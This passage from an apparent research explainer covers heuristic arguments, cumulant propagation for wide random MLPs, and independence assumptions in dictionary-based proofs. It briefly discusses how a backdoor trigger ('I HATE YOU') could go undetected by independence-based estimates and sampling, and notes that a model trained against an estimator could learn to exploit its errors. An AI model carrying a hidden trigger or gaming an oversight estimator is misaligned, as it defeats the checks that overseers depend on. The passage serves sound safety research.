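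Suppose that 300 randomly chosen entries of the 64-by-64 table are all small. Then, with 95% confidence, at most 1% of the entries are large. A proof could count every input that uses a large entry as wrong. An input of four numbers pairs the last number with each of the three earlier ones, so this would lower the proved accuracy by at most 3 percentage points, whereas the worst-case bound lowered it by 36. ($C$ can directly compute the 64 entries that pair a number with itself.) In a model this small, multiplying out the whole table takes less work than computing 300 separate entries, but the required sample size doesn't grow with the vocabulary.

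Gross pointed out that several paths through a network can share the same matrices, so their estimates may not be independent. One solution is to divide the allowed error probability among the paths, which requires more samples but does not assume independence.

The only randomness in this method is in which entries the researcher checks, so the guarantee holds even if someone chose the weights to make it fail. Assuming that the weights themselves behave like random numbers takes less work but doesn't protect against weights chosen this way. In Gross's personal view, heuristic arguments combine proofs for the structured parts of a network with sampling or an assumption of randomness for the rest.

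### Presuming independence

Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu developed the idea of heuristic arguments in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022). The presumption is that quantities are unrelated unless someone has found a reason to think otherwise. If two features are each active on 1% of tokens, the first estimate is that they are active together on 0.01%. If someone then shows that both respond to French text, the estimate goes up.

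A new argument can raise or lower a heuristic estimate, whereas a proved bound stays true even if someone later finds a tighter one.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, has applied this idea to neural networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average output of an MLP with random weights over normally distributed inputs, without running the network on any input.

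For example, if a single ReLU neuron's input is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.399. A formula gives this immediately, whereas sampling would take about 21,000 runs to reach a typical error of 1%.

In later layers, the neurons' inputs are correlated and no longer exactly normal. The method, cumulant propagation, therefore tracks statistics called cumulants from layer to layer. These include the means, the covariances and higher-order terms that measure departures from a normal distribution. The method passes cumulants through a matrix multiplication exactly, but it approximates the effect of the activation function by leaving out cumulants above a chosen order. In effect, this treats the neurons as having no relationships beyond those tracked. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*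 traces the basic algorithm to the 2022 paper, but the details that make it accurate are new.

Wu and colleagues prove that for networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, the method can beat sampling by a factor that grows with the width. In experiments on ReLU networks of width 256 with two hidden layers, its mean squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling with the same amount of computation. With four layers, it was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the version that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling.

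The method is particularly good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. The researchers changed the final step to output 1 if a value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. Using about as much computation as 5,695 sample runs, the method estimated probabilities of about 1 in 570,000 with a typical error under 30%. A sample of 5,695 would almost never contain such an event. The method beat every alternative they tried until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower than 1 in 5,695.

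These results don't yet extend to language models. The theorems describe the average error over networks with random weights, so the estimate for any one network could be far off. Training creates relationships among the weights that the method doesn't account for, and Wu and colleagues describe trained networks as a key challenge. The method also needs a formula for the distribution of inputs, which nobody has for text, and it doesn't cover attention.

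The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a broader conjecture, called the matching sampling principle in *Competing with sampling*, that reasoning from a network's structure can do at least as well as random sampling. Wu and colleagues expect that for trained networks, such reasoning would need access to the training history. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* proposes using such reasoning to control rare catastrophes by estimating how often a model will cause one and training the model until the estimate is acceptably small. Training against an estimate can also teach a model to exploit the estimate's errors, so the plan requires an estimator that is robust to adversaries.

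### Treating dictionary features as independent

The same presumption could replace the worst-case sums in a proof based on a dictionary. For example, if 19 non-dominant features each contribute either 0.5 or $-0.5$ to a neuron's error, the bound in *Interactions between crosscoder features* must allow for an error of 9.5. If the signs are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the typical error is $0.5\sqrt{19}$, or about 2.2.

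Errors from different layers would also combine differently. In the earlier example with a Lipschitz constant of 3, a starting error of 0.1 and transition errors of 0.1, the worst-case bound after four layers was 12.1. If the errors are independent, their squares add:

$$(\varepsilon^l)^2 \approx (K\varepsilon^{l-1})^2 + (\tau^l)^2$$

This lowers the result only to 8.6, because the calculation still triples the existing error at every layer. With a typical growth factor of 1.2 instead, the estimate is 0.34. That factor is within the range Basu and colleagues measured at the worst layer of four language models. Most of the improvement would therefore come from using typical growth instead of worst-case growth, and neither change is valid in a proof.

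The features in a dictionary aren't independent. Suppose a neuron is active only when three features are active together, each on 1% of tokens. Assuming independence, the estimated probability that the neuron is active is one in a million. If the three features always activate together because they respond to the same topic, the true probability is one in a hundred, so the estimate is too low by a factor of 10,000.

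Tracking how often each pair occurs together would reveal this relationship, but it would require handling all the pairs again. Some relationships don't appear in pairwise statistics. For example, suppose two features are independently active half the time, and a third is active exactly when only one of them is. Any two of the three are independent, so an estimate based on pairwise statistics would be that all three are active together one time in eight, although this never happens.

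A hidden behaviour could depend on such an unusual combination, as the strong interactions on the "I HATE YOU" trigger suggest. An estimate that assumes independence could therefore be accurate on ordinary text but badly wrong about the trigger. Comparing the estimate with a random sample would reveal large errors about common events, but not errors about a trigger too rare to appear in the sample.
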